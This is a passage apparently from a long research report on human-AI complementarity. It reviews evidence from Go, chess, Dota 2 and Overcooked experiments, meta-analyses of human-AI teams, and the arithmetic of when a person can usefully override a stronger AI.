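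The blind spot is the kind of error that makes human-AI complementarity possible, because an amateur is right where the program is badly wrong. A partner who knew about the rings and could override KataGo might save games it would otherwise lose. Neither group tested such a team, however, and the partner would have to trust their own judgement even when KataGo put its chance of winning at 99 percent. In the study by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians corrected an AI less when it was much stronger than they were, so it would be risky to assume Go players would do better.

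The human partner would also have little to do in ordinary games. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues, who needed another AI to find the weakness, knew of nobody who had exploited it before. Gwern's estimate may therefore be about right for normal play, but a person could still be useful years later as a guard against a hostile opponent.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

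DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo had made people better players is easier to check, because professional games are on record. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two:

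- decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 60 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 55 percent, the player scores 95.

The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues define a novel move as the first in a game to produce a sequence not seen in any earlier game. In their regression, novel moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points and other moves by about 0.6. Novel moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than the rest, and this gap almost disappeared. These differences are small for a single move, but each player makes about 30 of a game's first 60 moves.

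Players might have just memorized the programs' moves, so the researchers looked for improvement where memory would help little. When they removed the 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the remaining moves still showed a similar rise. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

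These checks make pure memorization unlikely, but Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not prove AI caused the improvement. Many professionals now train with KataGo or similar programs, and KataGo may also rate players higher if they have picked up its preferences, a problem like the one Regan had with Rybka. Most of those preferences are probably sound, since these programs are far stronger than people.

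Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how interconnected positions were rather than how well people played. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fate of each group of stones depended on the rest of the board, then combined the estimates into one number, which is high when a single move can affect many areas at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this number peaked between 2016 and 2019, then stayed above its pre-2016 level and close to that of a strong program.

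However, the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. Players also still find such positions difficult. Their error rates climb as fights accumulate in the middle game, while engines' error rates seem to stay low.

This benefit raises the human-alone score. It is not augmentation as defined earlier, because the players have no AI help during the game. It could help or hurt a human-AI team. A better player can catch more errors, but a player who has learned the program's ideas may also make more of the same errors as the program.

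### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

DeepMind later studied whether people could learn ideas that a program had not been designed to explain. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes internally when it processes a chess position. They looked for simple patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and called each pattern a concept.

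The researchers tried teaching these candidates to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and dropped the 97.6 percent that proved useless for teaching. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because those fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

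| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to come out better after a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

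Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for stranger moves in general, without teaching them any particular idea. The researchers had checked for a similar effect in the weaker program by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, from which it learned less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Still, the study was a serious attempt to make a superhuman program useful to experts, and it gives DeepMind's talk of learning from AI more substance than an exhibition game could.

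Three games in July 2026 showed a little more clearly how far learning has taken the best human player. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, played KataGo with a two-stone head start and extra time because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. He lost the first game and won the next two. In the last game he had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The two stones gave him an estimated 18.5-point lead at the start, and he won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven points on him despite losing.

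## Dota 2: OpenAI Five as a teammate

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Players collect gold to make their heroes stronger, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy base called the Ancient. A game takes about 45 minutes. Unlike in chess or Go, each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

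OpenAI spent ten months training a team of five bots called OpenAI Five. On 13 April 2019, the bots beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The first game lasted 30 minutes and the second 20, according to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*. The match was limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let one player control several units at once.

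OpenAI also put people and bots on the same team at the event. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played with three bots against two other commentators, Capitalist and ODPixel, who also had three bots.

### A surprise, by OpenAI's own account

Before the event, OpenAI promised to "concretely demonstrate" AI's ability to enhance what people can do. Two days after it, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the bots' ability to play with people presented "a compelling vision for the future of human-AI interaction". In the same post, OpenAI explained that the training "focuses exclusively on beating other bots".

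In the lab's technical paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that each of the five heroes ran on a separate copy of the same neural network. In training, the bots played 80 percent of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions. They earned rewards for winning and for useful steps along the way, such as collecting resources, minus whatever the opposing team earned. By April 2019 they had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, and all their teammates in training had been copies of themselves.

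OpenAI said it was "very surprised" at how well the bots played with people. It had considered a mixed match at the 2018 world championship, but assumed that this would need special training. OpenAI may have discovered the bots' ability some months before the event, since the World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* reported in July 2018 that the bots kept cooperating when a human replaced one of them.

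Cooperation with people was therefore a by-product of the training, which OpenAI noticed and then presented as a vision. This is good evidence that cooperation did not guide the design of OpenAI Five, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was insincere, since a lab can discover something by accident and then decide to pursue it. OpenAI did name "true human-AI cooperation" as one direction its Dota 2 work might take, alongside learning from less data.

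In the technical paper, published in December 2019, Berner and colleagues gave their goal as finding the strategy most likely to beat professional players. For their follow-up, they trained a second set of bots from scratch with the final settings, and it won over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. The main text gives no results for games with people and bots as teammates, and the conclusion is about applying more computing power to contests between two opposing teams.

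### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play with or against the bots in an online event called the Arena. More people played with the bots (18,689) than against them (15,019), according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

In the competitive mode, the bots faced 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. Excluding the 3,140 games that human players abandoned, often because they were losing, the bots won 99.0 percent. Only 29 teams beat them. The bots did not learn during the event, so a team that found a winning method could repeat it. WIN.gg reports that two teams had winning streaks of three to ten games.

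OpenAI published much less about the cooperative mode. In a post written before the Arena opened, it reported that testers felt supported by the bots, learned from playing alongside them and generally had fun. Sheever recalled that a bot had died trying to help her, apparently trusting that she knew what she was doing when she didn't. "But, you know, he believed in me," she said, adding that human teammates seldom did. Her story suggests that the bot was a pleasant teammate, but by her account it died supporting a mistake.

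Enjoyment and learning are worthwhile, but they do not show whether people helped the bots win. OpenAI could have tested this by matching mixed teams against teams of five bots. The AI-alone baseline would have needed no extra games, because five bots win half their games on average against five identical bots. OpenAI also had a baseline for teams of people, who won about 1 percent of their games against the bots in the competitive Arena. If a team of two people and three bots had won 30 percent, the bots would have greatly augmented the people, but the team would still have been worse than five bots. Complementarity would require the mixed team to win more than half its games.

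Neither OpenAI's post nor the main text of its paper reports such a comparison. The mixed match at the April event could not provide one because both teams combined humans and AI, as in Pair Go.

Even a mixed team that won often might not have been cooperating much. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that mixed teams in Dota 2 might have succeeded because of the bots' individual ability. A bot that fights extremely well helps its team even if it can't predict what its human teammates will do.

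### Why self-play can produce a poor partner

OpenAI had reason to be surprised, because self-play tends to produce agents that cooperate well only with themselves. Imagine two chefs who must carry food around a ring-shaped kitchen. They can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works equally well, but if they walk in opposite directions they block each other. An agent that controls both chefs might learn as follows:

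1. At first both chefs move at random, and by luck a few early deliveries happen when both are walking clockwise.
2. Training strengthens whatever came before a delivery. Both chefs run on the same network, so both become more likely to walk clockwise.
3. After enough games, neither ever walks anticlockwise, and the agent gets no more practice with a partner who does.
4. A person joins and walks anticlockwise. The agent keeps walking into them.

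Researchers call an arbitrary shared habit of this kind a convention. The agent's training score doesn't reveal the problem, because the agent and its copy share the convention and score very well together. Some conventions are much harder for a person to guess than a walking direction. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must help each other with a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

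Self-play causes less trouble in competitive games, and Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why. In the competitive one, the AI chooses the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the AI chooses the option that is worth 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake. An AI that has planned for perfect play can only gain from an opponent's errors, but it can lose badly from a partner's. The argument assumes that the AI plays perfectly, so it doesn't rule out the ring attacks on KataGo.

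### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, most of them to make coordination difficult, including a ring like the one above.

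The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a model to imitate the players. They then trained three kinds of AI partner. The first learned by playing with copies of itself, the second learned in a small group of AIs that played with each other, and the third learned by playing with the imitation model. They recruited 60 people online, and each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of partner.

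People scored significantly more with the AI trained on the human model than with either of the other agents. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned the other agents' habits and adjusted to them.

The result also depends a little on which games one counts. The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the person seemed more interested in obstructing the AI than in cooking. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the lead over the agent trained in a group remained significant.

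In one kitchen with two pots, the researchers saw that the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. It stood waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other. In the ring, it usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until they gave way.

A Dota 2 team can probably tolerate habits like these better than two chefs in a narrow corridor, because its heroes have a large map and can often act separately. OpenAI also randomly varied the heroes and items during training, which may have kept the bots from relying on a few fixed routines.

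### Fictitious Co-Play

Training on a human model requires recordings of people, which are expensive to collect. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind presented a method that doesn't need these recordings. They called it Fictitious Co-Play, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. In the second stage, they trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 of these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

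Training with less skilled partners was essential, as an agent that has only worked with experts is apparently not much use to a beginner. When the new agent was paired with a model of a human player, the team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with the fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with changing AI partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any other agent, including one trained on a human model, as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. People also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained on the human model (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got "stuck" until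 the person moved.

DeepMind paid for all of this work. It is much better evidence than Pair Go that the lab took collaboration seriously as a research goal, because its researchers trained an agent to work with people and measured whether it did. But they used one small cooking game, and they compared AI partners with each other rather than with an all-AI team.

Later work showed some limits of the method. The training partners all play to score points and differ mainly in skill and convention, but people may also have preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the same pot anyway, and the resulting soup didn't match any order.

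Agents may also fail to adjust when their partner leaves jobs undone. *PopGen* (2026) paired several agents with simulated partners that did only part of the work. One partner filled the pot but did not start it. The self-play agent picked up a dish about 22 times per game but never started the pot or served any soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent picked up fewer dishes and also served no soup. An agent trained with a more varied set of partners started the pot in some games but served less than one soup per game on average.

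### Partners for strangers in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work adds variety to training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained an agent with a wide range of flawed partners and tested it with 40 people. They scored higher with it than with the alternatives and collided with it less often per soup delivered.

Another approach is to train agents in many different kitchens. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that this might teach an agent general habits that people share, even through self-play. In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens made agents better partners for people.

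In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They also trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In one situation, the agent relied on a skilled partner to finish filling a second pot, but it was more likely to complete the first pot itself when its partner was poorly trained.

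In tests with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and the method of Jha and colleagues. People rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The result is more impressive because the agent had never trained in the two test kitchens, while four of the five other methods had trained in each of them separately.

General-purpose language models have since produced good partners without any specialised training method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) to write a program that plays a cooperative game. Each agent had up to two hours to improve its program by watching it play with a copy of itself. The researchers then paired the program with one from a separate run. The table gives average scores in one kitchen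 of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the cooking game. The first two rows come from earlier work.

| How the player was made | With a copy of itself | With one from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 |

The self-play agent lost most of its score when paired with a partner trained by the same method in a separate run. The programs the language models wrote lost almost nothing. Memory of the game is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens.

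The coding agents were also good at following conventions that people had written down. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a description of the conventions that many human Hanabi players use, its programs scored 20.3 points out of 25 when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. Two copies of that bot score 21.1 together. The best of the earlier methods, which could not read the description, scored about 5.6.

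The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to get the highest score with a copy of themselves instead of an unfamiliar partner, the stronger models wrote programs that relied more on private conventions. So a more capable model can be a better or worse partner depending on what its developer asks for, and OpenAI asked its Dota 2 bots only to win.

But no people took part in these games, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people outside the games. The study by Zhang and colleagues is still better evidence of how people and AI play together.

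### A good partner and a useful person

Most of these experiments compare AIs to find the best partner for a person. They can show that an AI cooperates well without showing that the person adds anything to the team. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), for example, 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen and scored higher with the best AI partner than people did with a human expert. That is a reason to replace the expert with the AI, but it doesn't show whether to keep the other person.

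Whether a person adds value depends on who or what would otherwise take their place. If nobody would, almost any help is welcome, since two chefs can usually carry more than one can. Some kitchens require two. In one of Carroll and colleagues' designs, one chef can reach the onions and dishes but not the pots, and the other can reach only the pots and the serving counter. A person is indispensable there if no other partner is available, but a second AI could do the same job. When a second AI is available, the fair comparison is between a team of one person and one AI and a team of two AIs.

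Carroll and colleagues made this comparison in simulation. They trained an AI with the same model of a human player that it would be tested with, which gave it the best possible chance to learn its partner's habits. The pair still generally scored lower than two self-play agents, because the human model played worse than a second agent.

Carroll and colleagues found one exception. In a kitchen where the two chefs have different advantages, an AI paired with a model of a human player outscored two AIs when the 

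players were on particular sides. They suggest that the human model filled a role that the AI had trouble learning. This is complementarity of a sort, although the human was simulated, and it might disappear if someone trained an AI to fill that role.

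## Controlled experiments on human-AI teams

Few of the game experiments compared a mixed team with an AI-only one, but researchers have tested people alone, the AI alone and the team in many experiments on other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues did a meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of such experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments.

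One experiment might record how many images people classify correctly, and another how far off their estimates of house prices are. To put such results on one scale, the researchers converted each into an effect size called Hedges' g. It measures a difference in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average:

- g = (team average − comparison average) ÷ standard deviation

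If the standard deviation is 10 points and the team scores 5 points more than people alone, g is 0.5. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Many of the 106 experiments tested several versions of a team, so together they produced 370 effect sizes.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The table gives the pooled results. The last column shows the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

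| Experiments | Team compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making decisions | Better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | Better of the two alone | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | Better of the two alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
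| AI better than people | Better of the two alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row shows augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. The second row shows no complementarity on average.

Teams did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing from a fixed set of options. This difference is statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks is not, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that some parts of creative work suit people and others suit AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval runs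 from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result could easily be chance.

Which partner was stronger mattered more than anything else the researchers examined. Teams did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This counts against lasting complementarity, because as AI improves, it becomes better than people at more tasks. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not show what happens when only the AI improves.

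The studies go up to June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of them used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended generative AI, which produces text and images, as a promising way to achieve complementarity in creative work.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

The same three researchers have since studied how human-AI teams perform with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update with little human involvement. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

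People again did better with generative AI than without it (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but human-AI teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result uses only 171 effect sizes, 9 percent of the total, because the rest came from experiments that did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight of its 54 experiments, which had unusual results, reduced the loss to −0.20.

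Teams that divided the work did better on both measures, which fits the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues gave in 2024 for the advantage of creative tasks. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this one as an idea to test in future experiments.

The agents might also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 percent of the first decisions about which papers might qualify and 83 percent of the final ones. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked. A bigger limitation is that the agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to appear, so the results provide little evidence about the newest models.

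AI can improve people's performance on average without helping in every case. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, asked teams to check whether published social science research could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did no better than the human-only teams.

### How often a person can afford to be wrong

An example shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person is right on 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the person is just as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. They are then both right on 72 cases and both wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the AI is right on 18 and the person on 8.

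If the team keeps every answer they agree on, only those 26 cases can change the result. Let *h* be the share of the 8 cases in which the person's right answer prevails, and *w* the share of the 18 in which the person's wrong answer prevails:

- team score = 72 + 8*h* + 18(1 − *w*) = 90 + 8*h* − 18*w*

The team beats the AI only if 8*h* is greater than 18*w*. If the person prevails in 40 percent of the 8 cases, the team gains 3.2 correct answers. The person must then wrongly override the AI in fewer than 3.2 of the 18 cases (17.8 percent). The table shows how this limit changes with the AI's accuracy when the person and the 40 percent stay the same.

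| AI's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Limit on wrong overrides | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 cases | 16 cases | 40% | 6.4 cases |
| 90% | 8 cases | 18 cases | 17.8% | 3.2 cases |
| 95% | 4 cases | 19 cases | 8.4% | 1.6 cases |
| 99% | 0.8 cases | 19.8 cases | 1.6% | 0.3 cases |

A team can outperform the AI alone if the person is as accurate as the AI and has any ability to tell good overrides from bad ones. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the person must be about 25 times as likely to override it in disagreements where the person is right as in those where the person is wrong. Even with no wrong overrides, such a person would add only about one correct answer in 300 cases.

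In one of the seven clinical datasets from Campagner and colleagues, twelve radiologists classified knee scans, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. They kept their original answer in 91 percent of the 223 cases where only they had been right. They also kept it in 84 percent of the 284 cases where only the AI was right, which was above the limit of about 71 percent for matching the AI's accuracy. As a result, the team was 77 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the AI alone. Teams did better than both partners in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the clinicians were initially at least slightly more accurate than the AI.

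### Whether people can learn when to override

Those radiologists kept their answers almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right. People might do better if they found out after each case whether they or the AI had been right, but participants in most experiments never find out.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. The researchers, mostly from German institutions including the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, estimated how teams performed with and without feedback, compared with the better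 of the human or AI alone.

| Condition | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are based on the idea that an explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive unless people have learned from experience which explanations to trust. The estimated difference between these rows is large (0.60), but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

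The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, suggests that the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic," according to Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). That may be true of what teams could achieve with better training, but the positive result for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. The experiments with feedback may also have differed from the others in ways that helped the teams. Berger and colleagues found an effect in the same direction after accounting separately for each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis, but they say only experiments that vary feedback directly can show that it is the cause.

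Learning can also improve a team without producing complementarity. In three studies with records of every decision, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its accuracy. This brings the team's score closer to the AI's, but to exceed it, people must also learn to recognise the AI's errors.

Feedback is often harder to get at work than in a laboratory. A manager who rejects a job applicant on an AI's advice may never find out how that person would have done. Stefan Herzog, who helped lead the study, told Max Planck Neuroscience that a chatbot can't provide the missing feedback by grading its own advice, because its answers can be wrong.

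Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to correct it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI assistant. But when they lost access after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Because access was randomised, these experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the reanalysis. However, they did not measure how well people judged the AI's advice, and the effect of ten minutes' use may not last.

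### When the person and the AI make the same errors

The override arithmetic assumed independent errors, but people and AI often find the same cases difficult. Suppose the person in the example is right on only 4 of the AI's 10 errors instead of 8, but is still right on 80 cases overall. The two then disagree on 18 cases, and the AI is right on 14 of them. If the person again prevails in 40 percent of the cases where only the person is right, the limit on wrong overrides falls from 17.8 percent to 11.4 percent.

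Error correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two partners err on exactly the same cases, and in the modified example it is one third. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) present a theorem that sets a threshold for error correlation. Below it, some method of combining the two answers can beat the better partner. At or above it, they state, no method that uses only the two answers and each partner's confidence can. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than guessing, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. It is lower when there are more than two options, and for ten options they divide it by three.

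The researchers compared the theory with data from an experiment in which 145 people and 20 AI models sorted images into 16 categories. They formed 4,000 human-AI pairs and combined each pair's answers with a formula. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percent on average over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3 percent, which could be due to chance.

The data support the general idea better than the exact threshold. Guo and colleagues note that their formula is exact only near chance accuracy. For a person at 80 percent and an AI at 90 percent, it gives a threshold of 3.1, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The claim that success is impossible above the threshold is also doubtful. Their model treats each partner's evidence as a signal with bell-curve noise. Averaging two equally accurate signals of this kind cancels some of the noise unless the noise is perfectly correlated,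 so an ideal way of combining them should improve accuracy at least slightly at any correlation below 1.

The theorem applies only to combining finished answers. Guo and colleagues say that teams might exceed its bounds when the person and the AI discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither had at first. A programmer and a coding agent revising a design together are closer to this case than to two radiologists voting on a scan.

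But combining answers by formula can be useful, because it does not depend on a person deciding when to override the AI. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* reports a method that gives more weight to whichever partner is more confident. The combination did better than either partner alone, even on tasks where the AI was already better than the person. This suggests that people can have useful information without being good at using it to correct an AI. The method would also change people's role, since they would give an independent opinion and a program would make the decision, much as programs came to choose between chess engines.

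### When advice makes people worse

The habit of double-counting evidence, described earlier, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose someone must decide whether a claim is true and starts out with no view either way. They have two clues:

1. The first clue favours "true" by 3 to 1, and the second favours "false" by 4 to 1. Together they make the odds 3 to 4, so the person should answer "false."
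2. An AI that has only the first clue advises "true," at odds of 3 to 1.
3. The person doesn't realise that the AI used a clue they already had. They count it again, get odds of 9 to 4, and change their answer to "true."

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse this kind of mistake in a model of yes-or-no decisions. Their group, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also developed the model of overlapping information described earlier. The new version adds trust, the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. In the example, a person who gave the AI's advice only a fifth of its full weight would have kept the right answer, so some distrust can protect people who tend to count evidence twice.

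A more capable AI can make a person less accurate if they trust it fully, already have more than half of its evidence, and ignore that overlap, because it gives them more evidence to count twice. The loss can be small. For a person who is 80 percent accurate alone and already has 80 percent of the AI's evidence, the formula gives a loss of at most about 0.6 percentage points.

Distrusting an AI lowers a team's accuracy when the AI is much better than the person. Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 points. But people gave its evidence only about 0.285 of the ideal weight, so they treated evidence that justified odds of 9 to 1 as if it justified less than 2 to 1.

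OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, did better alone than with a person. Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker one, was about as accurate alone as with a person. The researchers estimate that ideal trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The team would still be less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Both models are now old, so people would probably add even less to a newer one on questions of this kind.

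The researchers also propose changing the AI. If a model learns more about a subject without regard to what people already know, the share of its evidence that they already have should stay about the same on average. Developers could instead train it to supply what its users lack, which could improve the team even if the AI's accuracy stayed the same. A lab designing for complementarity would want to know what its users already know, which gives a practical way to tell whether a lab has that goal. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, the researchers also suggest changing the interface. For example, when a program and a radiologist agree, the program could show how uncertain its conclusion is, so that the radiologist does not mistake agreement for proof.

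### A team that did better than both

*AI Agents for Inventory Control*, mentioned earlier, shows that people can still improve on a language model under favourable conditions. In its experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of a clothing product in a classroom game that used sales data from the retailer H&M. In each period they saw their stock, the orders on their way and past demand, and chose how many units to order. They earned money on each sale and paid to store what was left over. Their final score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand without storing anything, which is practically impossible.

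Each participant could play three games, each with a different kind of help, in random order. The researchers also ran the planning algorithm alone and with the language model. Their main results use Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model.

| Who decided | Help | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model | Algorithm | 0.482 |
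| Language model | Algorithm, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Algorithm and language model | 0.534 |

The gain of about 10 percent reported earlier is relative to a baseline of 0.484, slightly above the table's 0.482. The researchers estimate that a result this strong would occur by chance about 1 time in 10,000. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

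People seem to have helped by noticing changes that the model missed. They departed from its advice most after sudden jumps in demand. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way and so ordered too little. The model did not always catch this, and people corrected it by ordering more. In another game, involving a blazer, people ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could also reason about all of these things. The researchers conclude that people and the model had similar abilities but did not always fail at the same time, as expected if their errors had a low correlation.

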